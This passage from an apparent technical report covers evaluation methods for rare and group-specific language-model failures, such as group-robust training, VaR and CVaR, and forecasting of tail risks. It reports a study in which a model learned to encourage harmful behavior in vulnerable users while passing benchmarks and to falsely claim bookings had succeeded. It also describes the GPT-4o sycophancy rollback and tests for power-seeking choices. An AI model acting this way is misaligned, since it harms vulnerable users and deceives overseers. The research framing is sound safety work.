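The method did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. In the first, Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups based on features such as age and coffee expertise. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person and used other people's ratings to measure utility. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

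| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffee | Worst group's distortion, sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training (all options equally likely) | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, both methods that ignored groups raised average utility above the untrained level but lowered it for several groups. The worst-off group would have done better with coffee chosen at random. The simulated raters always chose the option they had rated higher, a case the theory's guarantees don't cover, but GLHF kept its advantage when Brodkey and colleagues added noise. The results probably overstate that advantage somewhat, because the researchers chose the groups after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings.

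### When a vulnerable minority approves of bad answers

In the college example, low-income students dislike the answer that fails them, but the majority's approval outweighs their ratings. Training on approval can also fail people who like the answer they get. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examines what happens when developers train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

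The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models produced the users' ratings, and the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The next round used the updated model.

In the therapy-talk environment, simulated users described a problem such as a temptation to use drugs. Most rated the model highly when it gave sound advice. A minority, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", gave high ratings when it encouraged the harmful behavior. The background descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

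Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while continuing to give the others appropriate advice. If sound advice pleases 98% of users and harmful encouragement pleases the other 2%, a model that treats everyone alike can please at most 98%, while one that can tell the two groups apart can please everyone. Training on average approval therefore favors telling them apart, because it raises the average slightly without losing approval from the majority.

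Standard tests did not detect the change in the model trained with 2% gameable users. Its scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Williams and colleagues think this is because the benchmark prompts lack the cues that trigger the behavior. Testing on conversations like those in training could reveal the behavior, but usually only the developer has such conversations.

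The obvious fixes had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but had a side effect in another environment, where the model's flight-booking tool failed. The model learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect than the false claims of successful bookings it learned to make without the filter.

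The main weakness of this study is that both the users and their ratings were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small share of real users would reward harmful answers, which seems plausible. They also found harmful behavior in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters after similar training, though these too are small by current standards. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made models better at convincing real human evaluators that wrong answers were right. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines how to measure and detect manipulation that targets vulnerable users.

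### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

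The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the positive aggregate results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

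The rollout finished on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version of the model the next day.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they measured whether users liked the answers, and the update had trained the model partly on the same thing. Approval would rise whether the advice had improved or the model had become more flattering. OpenAI describes a general change in the model's behavior, so the incident doesn't confirm that real training produces the selective targeting in Williams and colleagues' simulations. It does show that a large developer can release a harmful update based on average approval.

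OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

### Training for the worst-off group

RePO stops very safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. Group-robust training does something similar for people, by preventing gains for one group from offsetting losses for another. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all the data, whereas group distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this to DPO. They add a group label to each prompt and train as follows:

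1. Pick a comparison at random from the pooled data and note the rater's group.
2. Compute the loss, which is high if the model favors the answer that the rater rejected.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss / s), where s is the group's share of the data and η is a small constant. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model on this comparison, with a step proportional to the group's weight divided by s.

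Groups with high losses get more weight, so the model learns more from them. Ramesh and colleagues tested this method on survey data about opinions in different countries. It improved results for the worst-off groups and narrowed the gaps between groups.

Dividing by s compensates for small groups coming up less often, but it also makes the updates to their weights noisier. With η = 0.01, a comparison with a loss of 0.7 raises the weight of a group with half the data by 1.4% before rescaling, but doubles the weight of a group with 1% of the data. A few careless ratings from a small group can therefore steer training for a while.

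MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, groups raters by their choices, so it doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, and refits each reward model to its own raters. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusting the model to raise that group's reward. The developer still has to choose the number of groups and needs several comparisons from each rater to sort them reliably.

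In one of their experiments, the answers of the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat those of the original model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a single reward model and a 10:1 majority, the win rates were 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. In two other experiments, the minority's win rate was also about 10 points higher with MaxMin-RLHF. The majority sometimes did slightly worse than with a single reward model, by about a point at most. But each test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 14 points, so the tests could easily have missed a drop of several points for the majority.

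The college example shows how protecting the worst-off group can lower the average:

| What the model does | High-income users | Low-income users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Always gives B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Gives B 54.5% of the time (max-min) | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Gives A to high-income and B to low-income users | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 |

If everyone must get the same mix, the max-min rule gives B just often enough to make the two groups equal. Compared with always giving B, this lowers the low-income students' utility by 0.455 and raises everyone else's by 0.045. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their max-min objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between it and the ordinary objective. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive training rules that maximize average utility while limiting the harm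 to any person or group, with max-min as a special case. In the example, a rule that guarantees each group at least 0.5 would always give B, for an average of 0.60. Whether society should put the worst-off first is a separate ethical question.

Minimizing the highest loss can also leave the other groups with worse answers than necessary. Suppose one group's loss can't go below 0.6, while another group's is 0.55 but could fall to 0.1. The highest loss is 0.6 either way, so helping the second group doesn't improve the objective. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by comparing each group with its own best result.

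The last row of the table is best for everyone, but it requires the assistant to know which students have low incomes. Users may not want to reveal their income, and the assistant may guess wrong. Information about users also makes it easier to exploit them. Williams and colleagues point out that harmful personalization can be indistinguishable from a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only certain cues trigger.

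Group-robust training on thumbs-up ratings would not have protected the gameable users in the experiment. Those users were happy with the harmful answers, so a method that prioritizes the least satisfied group would have prioritized other users. To protect gameable users, the developer needs a separate measure of whether the advice was good for them.

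## Measuring rare and severe failures

Group tests can miss a severe failure that is spread thinly over many groups. Tail metrics, which are common in finance, summarize the worst cases regardless of whom they affect. They're easy to compute from a set of losses, but a severe failure may be too rare to appear in the test at all.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let Q(q) be the q-quantile of the costs, as before. The value at risk at level β is the cost at a single high quantile:

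VaR_β = Q(β) = the smallest cost c such that at least a share β of cases cost c or less

The conditional value at risk is the average of all the quantiles from β upward, which is the average cost of the worst 1 − β of cases:

CVaR_β = (1/(1 − β)) × ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from β to 1

Suppose two models each have 1,000 conversations. Every conversation with model A has a loss of 1. With model B, 990 conversations have a loss of 0 and ten have a loss of 100.

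| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| 95% VaR | 1 | 0 |
| 99.5% VaR | 1 | 100 |
| 95% CVaR | 1 | 20 |

The means are equal, but model B has the better 95% VaR because all ten of its bad conversations lie beyond the 95% quantile. They would not affect that VaR even if the loss on each were a million. The 95% CVaR averages the worst 50 conversations, which for model B gives (10 × 100 + 40 × 0)/50 = 20.

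A limit on VaR is equivalent to a minimum pass rate. The 95% VaR is at most t exactly when at least 95% of cases have a loss of t or less. This makes the limit easy to explain and check, but it doesn't restrict how bad the other 5% can be.

CVaR has the opposite weakness, because it ignores everything outside the tail. Spectral risk measures are a compromise:

spectral risk = ∫ φ(q) × Q(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

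The weights φ(q) can't be negative, can't decrease as q rises, and must average 1. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 0 below β and 1/(1 − β) above it gives CVaR. The average of the mean and the 95% CVaR is also a spectral measure, with a risk of 1 for model A and 10.5 for model B. VaR is not a spectral measure, since it puts all the weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones above it. RAD, the training method that compares cost distributions, can use spectral weights.

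### Heavy users of GPT-5.6 Sol

Tail metrics are also useful for measuring ordinary resource use, such as the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model processes, which can determine how quickly a customer uses up a quota. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that, before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases in the long tail where usage was substantially higher. After the launch, OpenAI reset the quotas of paying users who had run out and lifted a five-hour usage limit, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Temporarily Expands GPT-5.6 Sol Access for Paid Users*, which also reports stronger demand than expected.

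Xu and Wu's own experiment, which gave GPT-5.5 and Sol the same benchmark items, shows how the middle and the tail can diverge.

| Total tokens per request, GPT-5.5 → Sol | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 992 → 1,118 (+13%) | 1,357 → 1,847 (+36%) | 3,339 → 5,613 (+68%) |
| Omni-MATH | 3,684 → 3,527 (−4%) | 4,150 → 4,211 (+1%) | 8,751 → 9,128 (+4%) |
| SuperGPQA | 824 → 702 (−15%) | 1,087 → 954 (−12%) | 2,767 → 2,244 (−19%) |

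The 95th percentile of token use is its 95% VaR. On IFBench, its percentage increase was five times the median's, and on Omni-MATH it rose while the median fell. On SuperGPQA, Sol used fewer tokens by all three measures. These are benchmark requests, so they don't show what Sol's heaviest users were doing. But a developer can record token use for every request, so its tail is much easier to measure than that of harmful answers.

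### CVaR as the worst average of any large group

CVaR also limits the average cost of every sufficiently large group. Take any group of m conversations out of 1,000, where m is at least 50. The group's total cost can't exceed the sum of the m highest costs, so its average can't exceed their average. That in turn can't exceed the average of the 50 highest costs, because adding cheaper conversations to an average never raises it. The 50 most expensive conversations reach this limit exactly. Therefore

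CVaR_β = the highest average cost of any group with a share of at least 1 − β

If the required share isn't a whole number of conversations, the group can include a fraction of one.

A 95% CVaR of 20 thus means that no group with at least 5% of the conversations has an average cost above 20. This holds for groups defined by language, age or a combination of features, including features that nobody recorded. As with failure rates, the mean alone gives a weaker limit. If costs can't be negative, a mean cost of 1 limits the group average to 1/0.05 = 20 for both models, but model A's CVaR lowers its limit to 1.

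The limit can be much too high when failures are random. Suppose every prompt has a 5% chance of an answer with a loss of 100, and all other answers have a loss of 0. The 95% CVaR is 100, because the worst 5% of answers all have a loss of 100. But every group of prompts has an expected loss of only 5. To assess groups of prompts, an evaluator can collect many answers to each prompt, average their losses, and compute the CVaR of those averages, which here would be close to 5.

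CVaR doesn't identify who is in the tail. Model B's ten bad conversations could be scattered at random, or they could all be Hindi questions about medicine. A new version could also harm ten different people instead, and CVaR would stay at 20. Worst-tail degradation, which averages the largest drops on individual questions, would detect that change.

CVaR averages the losses over a chosen share of the worst conversations, so a group smaller than that share can do far worse than the CVaR. If 0.1% of conversations have a loss of 100 and the rest have a loss of 0, the 95% CVaR is only 2. The 99.9% CVaR would be 100, but in a test of 1,000 conversations, its estimate would depend on a single conversation.

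Finally, CVaR depends heavily on the cost scale. For example, a model C with 50 moderately harmful conversations that cost 15 each and 950 that cost 0 has a 95% CVaR of 15, lower than model B's 20. If the evaluator had given a severe failure a cost of 60 rather than 100, model B's CVaR would be 12, lower than model C's. Automatic scores make this dependence on the cost scale worse. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace chat but acceptable in historical research.

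### Bounding the tail from a sample

A test gives only an estimate of the tail, and usually a noisy one, because few of the cases are in it. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, compute upper bounds that hold with a chosen confidence. They use them to select a system prompt. For each candidate system prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Collect the model's answers to a random sample of user queries and give each answer a cost.
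2. Compute an upper bound on the entire quantile function that holds with, say, 95% confidence.
3. Put this bound in place of Q in the formula for VaR, CVaR or another weighted average of quantiles.
4. Keep the system prompt if the result is below the limit.

In the paper's example, an organization has 25 candidate system prompts and wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score below 0.05. This requirement limits the 92.5% VaR. The method returns any candidates that meet it, and the organization can then choose the most helpful one.

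The second step can be very costly. The simplest bound comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which Chen and colleagues also describe. With confidence 1 − δ, the true share of answers at or below any given cost differs from the share in the sample by no more than

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For 1,000 conversations and 95% confidence, ε is 4.3 percentage points. Suppose all 1,000 have a loss of 1, as with model A, on a scale that goes up to 100. The bound must then allow for 4.3% of conversations in use having a loss of 100. The 95% CVaR could therefore be as high as (4.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1)/5, or about 86, although no loss in the sample is above 1. With 100,000 such conversations, the bound would fall to about 9.5. Zollo and colleagues can also use more elaborate bounds, such as Berk-Jones, which are tighter in the tail.

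Chen and colleagues control the tail by filtering answers instead of choosing a system prompt. The model produces several candidate answers to each prompt, and an automatic scorer rates them. The filter keeps the answers with a score below a cutoff λ. If it keeps none, the model declines to answer, which counts as a cost of zero. To choose λ, the developer has people rate all the candidate answers to a sample of n prompts. For each possible λ, the developer takes the worst human rating among the answers kept for each prompt and computes

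upper bound = estimated CVaR + z × σ/√n

Here σ measures how much the estimate depends on the particular sample, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The developer picks the highest λ for which the bound stays within the limit at that λ and at every lower one. The method uses ideas from conformal prediction and does not require the automatic scorer to agree with people. If the scorer is poor, the developer has to set a stricter cutoff, and the model declines more prompts.

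Chen and colleagues claim a finite-sample guarantee in their introduction, but their theorem for this method holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. This matters most when the tail is rare. For model B's 1,000 conversations, the formula gives an upper bound of about 30 on a CVaR estimated at 20. For model A's, the bound is exactly 1, because the costs never vary and σ is therefore zero. These examples don't meet the theorem's assumption that costs vary continuously, but they show that the formula estimates uncertainty from the tail cases in the sample, so it doesn't account for a kind of failure that the sample doesn't contain.

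### How many tests a rare failure demands

Suppose an evaluator tests n random conversations and finds no severe failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the solution for large n is

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. If one test fails, this upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

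| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| At most 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Small tests will usually miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 conversations. A claim about one group of prompts needs just as many test prompts from that group. If a test needs 300,000 medical emergencies and they make up 2% of prompts, a random sample would have to contain about 15 million prompts.

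These numbers also assume perfect grading. If the grader detects only half of all severe failures, a test of n conversations with no flagged failures supports a bound of 6/n rather than 3/n. A grader that wrongly flags one in 1,000 acceptable answers would produce about 300 false alarms in a test of 300,000, and people would have to review them all.

Even a proven failure rate of one in 100,000 allows 10,000 failures in a billion conversations. A billion is a realistic number, since deployed language models process billions of queries every day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

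### Rare distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these shares into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares had stayed the same, that would have been about 1.35 million and 630,000 people.

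Suppose the model gives a bad answer to 1% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. On the October figures, this would be 12,000 people, but only 1.5 in every 100,000 users. A test on 1,000 random users would include one or two such people and almost certainly no failures.

Developers therefore test these situations separately. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automatic graders found that 91% of the new GPT-5 model's answers complied with its policies, compared with 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the other 9%, like the results of its GPT-6 Astra tests, is not the failure rate in real use. Estimating how many people receive non-compliant answers would require the failure rate on typical conversations of this kind, which OpenAI did not publish. It did estimate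 that non-compliant answers on these subjects had fallen by 65% in real use.

The prevalence figures are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change them significantly and that it has to accept some false positives in detection. If a detector caught 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, then among a million users it would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag about 1,000. The failure rate is hard to measure too, because clinicians who judged whether the model's answers were desirable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

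A later update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports better results when risk becomes clear only gradually. In difficult tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The update gives no new estimate of how many users are in these situations.

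### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures from tests that are too small to contain them. Their method relies on each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, which may be measurable even if the prompt has never produced one. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Small probabilities add up over many prompts, so if 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

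The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume a shape called Gumbel for a transformed version of the elicitation probability, −log(−log p). This implies that

−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where p(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, and C and k are constants. They estimate the constants by fitting a straight line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

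For instance, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when n increases tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 at one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 at one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, so an attacker who repeated it 100 times would probably succeed.

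To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the models' two base versions. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, not just those in the tail.

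Some forecasts, however, were very wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The simpler method had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, so the same instructions in different words would not count. A developer can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

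They also forecast whether unusual system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. When no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, their forecasts of the highest probability of that choice were off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

A developer who uses such a forecast has to assume that the ten most dangerous test prompts already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. The developer must also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is doubtful when attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they could not run enough queries to check this directly.

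### Searching for rare failures in stages

Another approach is to search for severe failures while keeping track of how rare they are. An ordinary search for harmful prompts can find failures, but not their probability. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, propose a method called RareTrap that estimates both. It uses sequential Monte Carlo, which splits one rare event into a series of more common steps. Their main example is over-generation, in which a model produces an extremely long answer and wastes computing power. With a target of 20,000 tokens, the search works like this:

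1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and record the length of the model's answer to each.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the next threshold.
3. Make random changes to these prompts and reject any change that takes the answer below the threshold. The procedure is designed to produce a sample of what random prompts above the threshold would look like.
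4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the current sample reaches the target.

Each completed stage multiplies the final probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last sample, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 tests. The same number of purely random prompts would produce only about one such answer on average.

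GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, reached the target on an estimated 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of these cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no answer. Among ten open-weight models on the same prompt distribution, the estimates ranged from about 0.1% to 100%.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct random sampling in four settings. In each setting, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They did not check much rarer events and don't claim the same accuracy for them.

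The search needs a score that rises gradually as prompts get closer to causing the severe failure. Answer length can rise this way, but a pass-or-fail score can't show which prompts are closer. If a model refuses every request for a dangerous recipe until one prompt obtains it, the prompts that came close get the same score as the other refused prompts.

RareTrap's probabilities also depend on its artificial prompts. The method draws random numbers and uses a small language model's vocabulary to turn them into strings of 40 tokens, which are unlike most of what people write. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use. When they switched to a different small model but left Qwen3.8-27B unchanged, the estimated chance that Qwen3.8-27B would fall into extreme repetition dropped from 5% to 0.09%.

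## When the prompts in use differ from the prompts tested

Like RareTrap's estimates, ordinary test results depend on the prompts used, so an aggregate guarantee holds only for the distribution the test prompts came from. If people send a different mix of prompts, a model's average score can fall below the guaranteed level, and the ranking of two models can reverse, even if neither model changes.

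In the running example, medical emergencies made up 2% of the assistant's prompts. Suppose a hospital puts the assistant on its website, and their share rises to 10% while the share of everyday prompts falls from 90% to 82%.

| Group | Share in test | Share in use | Old pass rate | New pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 82% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Less common language | 8% | 8% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
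| Medical emergency | 2% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| All prompts, test shares | | | 0.892 | 0.921 |
| All prompts, shares in use | | | 0.892 | 0.885 |

The old version's pass rate stays at 0.892 because it does equally well on everyday prompts and emergencies. The new version's pass rate is 0.93 − 0.45e, where e is the share of emergencies, so it drops below the old version's once emergencies exceed about 8.4% of prompts. The test's confidence interval doesn't account for this change in the prompt distribution, because it covers only the chance variation in drawing prompts from the test distribution.

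### What reweighting can correct

Distribution shift can mean that the mix of known prompt types has changed, as it has here, or that users send types of prompt that were not in the test. It can also mean that the model behaves differently on the same type of prompt, for example because the developer has edited the system prompt or a search tool now returns different pages.

An evaluator can correct for a changed mix without running new tests. Each test prompt gets an importance weight:

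w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in the test

mean score in use = average of w(x) × s(x, y) over the test

In the example, the weights are 0.82/0.90 = 0.911 for everyday prompts, 1 for the less common language and 0.10/0.02 = 5 for emergencies. The new version's pass rate in use is therefore

0.90 × 0.911 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 1 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 5 × 0.50 = 0.885

This makes the result somewhat less precise. A test of 10,000 prompts contains only about 200 emergencies, which now count for a tenth of the result, so the margin of error grows from about 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points.

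Reweighting can't help with a new type of prompt, because the test has no scores for that type. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case like this. When employees began using a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw failures that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. Reweighting also fails when the model's behavior has changed, because the scores are out of date even if the weights are correct.

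Often the evaluator doesn't know the weights either. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants a language model to summarize doctors' notes. It has notes with good summaries from another hospital, but its own recent notes have no summaries and may involve a different mix of illnesses, such as more flu. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two hospitals' notes apart. Its predictions give an estimate of each note's weight, with a margin of error.
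2. Keep each of the other hospital's notes with probability w(x)/b, where b is at least as large as the largest weight.
3. Compute an upper bound on the quantiles of the cost from the notes that remain, then loosen it to allow for errors in the weights.

With the assistant's weights, b would be 5. The second step would keep all 200 emergencies, about 160 of the 800 prompts in the less common language, and about 1,640 of the 9,000 everyday prompts. This gives the right mix but discards 8,000 test results.

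Zollo and colleagues tested a correction for this shift on toxicity scores. They used 40,000 scored examples from a general chatbot dataset to bound the median toxicity of answers to deliberately hostile prompts. The actual median was 0.00083. A bound that ignored the shift was 0.00078, which was too low. The corrected bound of 0.01541 was valid, but it was about 19 times the actual median.

### Guarantees for a range of distributions

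A developer who can't predict the future mix can instead ask how bad the average could get under any distribution close to the test's. This is called a distributionally robust bound. One measure of closeness is the chi-square divergence:

D = average of (w(x) − 1)² over the test

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and about 0.33 for the shift to 10% emergencies. For every distribution with a divergence of at most r,

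mean cost in use ≤ mean cost in test + σ × √r

where σ is the standard deviation of the costs in the test. If a failure costs 1 and a pass costs 0, the new version has a mean cost of 0.079 and a σ of 0.27. With r = 0.33, its failure rate can't exceed about 0.233, so its pass rate is at least 0.767.

That is well below the actual rate of 0.885, because the bound must also cover distributions that concentrate on the prompts the model fails. A developer who assumes that only the mix of the three groups will change can use the standard deviation of the groups' failure rates, 0.09, which raises the guaranteed pass rate to about 0.87. CVaR, the highest average loss of any sufficiently large group, is also a robust bound, but it limits the weights themselves rather than the divergence.

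Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the chi-square version to protect groups that nobody has identified. They prove that a group with a share α of the prompts is always within a divergence of

r = (1/α − 1)²

of the whole, so a bound with that r covers the group's average. For a group with half the prompts, r is 1 and the new version's failure rate is at most 0.35. But r is 81 for a 10% group and 2,401 for a 2% group, and in both cases the bound on the failure rate is above 1, which is useless. The bound works best when members of a group have similar costs. It is loose when most of the severe failures are scattered through a group that does well on average.

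Conformal prediction can give each question a set of candidate answers. The ordinary method uses test results to decide how large the sets must be to contain the right answer, say, 90% of the time, which works only if the prompts in use resemble those in the test. One version for shifting prompts, weighted conformal prediction, counts each test result in proportion to w(x), the ratio of prompt x's frequency in use to its frequency in the test. It therefore needs accurate weights, no types of prompt that were missing from the test, and a model that behaves the same way on a given prompt as it did in the test.

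Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs none of these. It adjusts the error rate it aims for after each question:

new aim = old aim + γ × (target error rate − error)

Here the error is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, so each miss makes the next sets larger. If the target and the first aim are both 10% and γ is 0.01, the error rate over 10,000 questions will be within about 0.9 percentage points of the target, even if an adversary chooses the questions. But someone has to supply the right answer after every question, and the sets can grow until they include every candidate. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so the method could miss on every emergency prompt if emergencies are only 2% of prompts.

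### When badly served users leave

The model itself can change who uses it. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a group that gets worse results shrinks, contributes less data and gets still worse results from the next model. In each round,

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

and the share who stay falls as the group's average loss rises.

To see how this affects an average, suppose each of the assistant's users sends only one kind of prompt, the share of each group that stays equals that group's pass rate, and nobody new joins.

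| Group | Users before | Pass rate | Users after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 9,000 | 0.95 | 8,550 | 92.8% |
| Less common language | 800 | 0.70 | 560 | 6.1% |
| Medical emergency | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 1.1% |
| All users | 10,000 | 0.921 | 9,210 | 100% |

The average pass rate among the remaining users is 0.930, almost a percentage point higher than before, although no answer has improved. Under this rule, the average rises whenever groups have different pass rates, because the groups with low rates lose the most users. A developer can avoid being misled by also reporting the average with the original shares, which is still 0.921, and by tracking how many users each group has. If the next version learns from the remaining users' data, emergencies will have about half their previous influence on it.

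The loop can start even when two groups begin equal. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, a classifier initially served two groups of 1,000 users about equally well. Random variation then made one group slightly smaller, and each retraining favored the larger group a little more. In most runs, the classifier's accuracy on the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

They prevented this by training on a distributionally robust objective, which ignores examples with a loss below a threshold and penalizes the square of any excess above it. This kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 0.8. Unlike the group-robust training of Ramesh and colleagues, this method needs no group labels. However, corrupted or malicious examples also tend to have high losses, so the method gives them extra weight.

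The evidence from real people is more limited. Hashimoto and colleagues asked online workers to retype tweets using simple autocomplete systems and to say whether they would keep using them. Half the workers got tweets in African American English. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate many rounds of users leaving and the system being retrained. For the African American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with a slight decline for the other tweets. Nobody left a service in this experiment, and people who dislike a product may keep using it if they have no good alternative.

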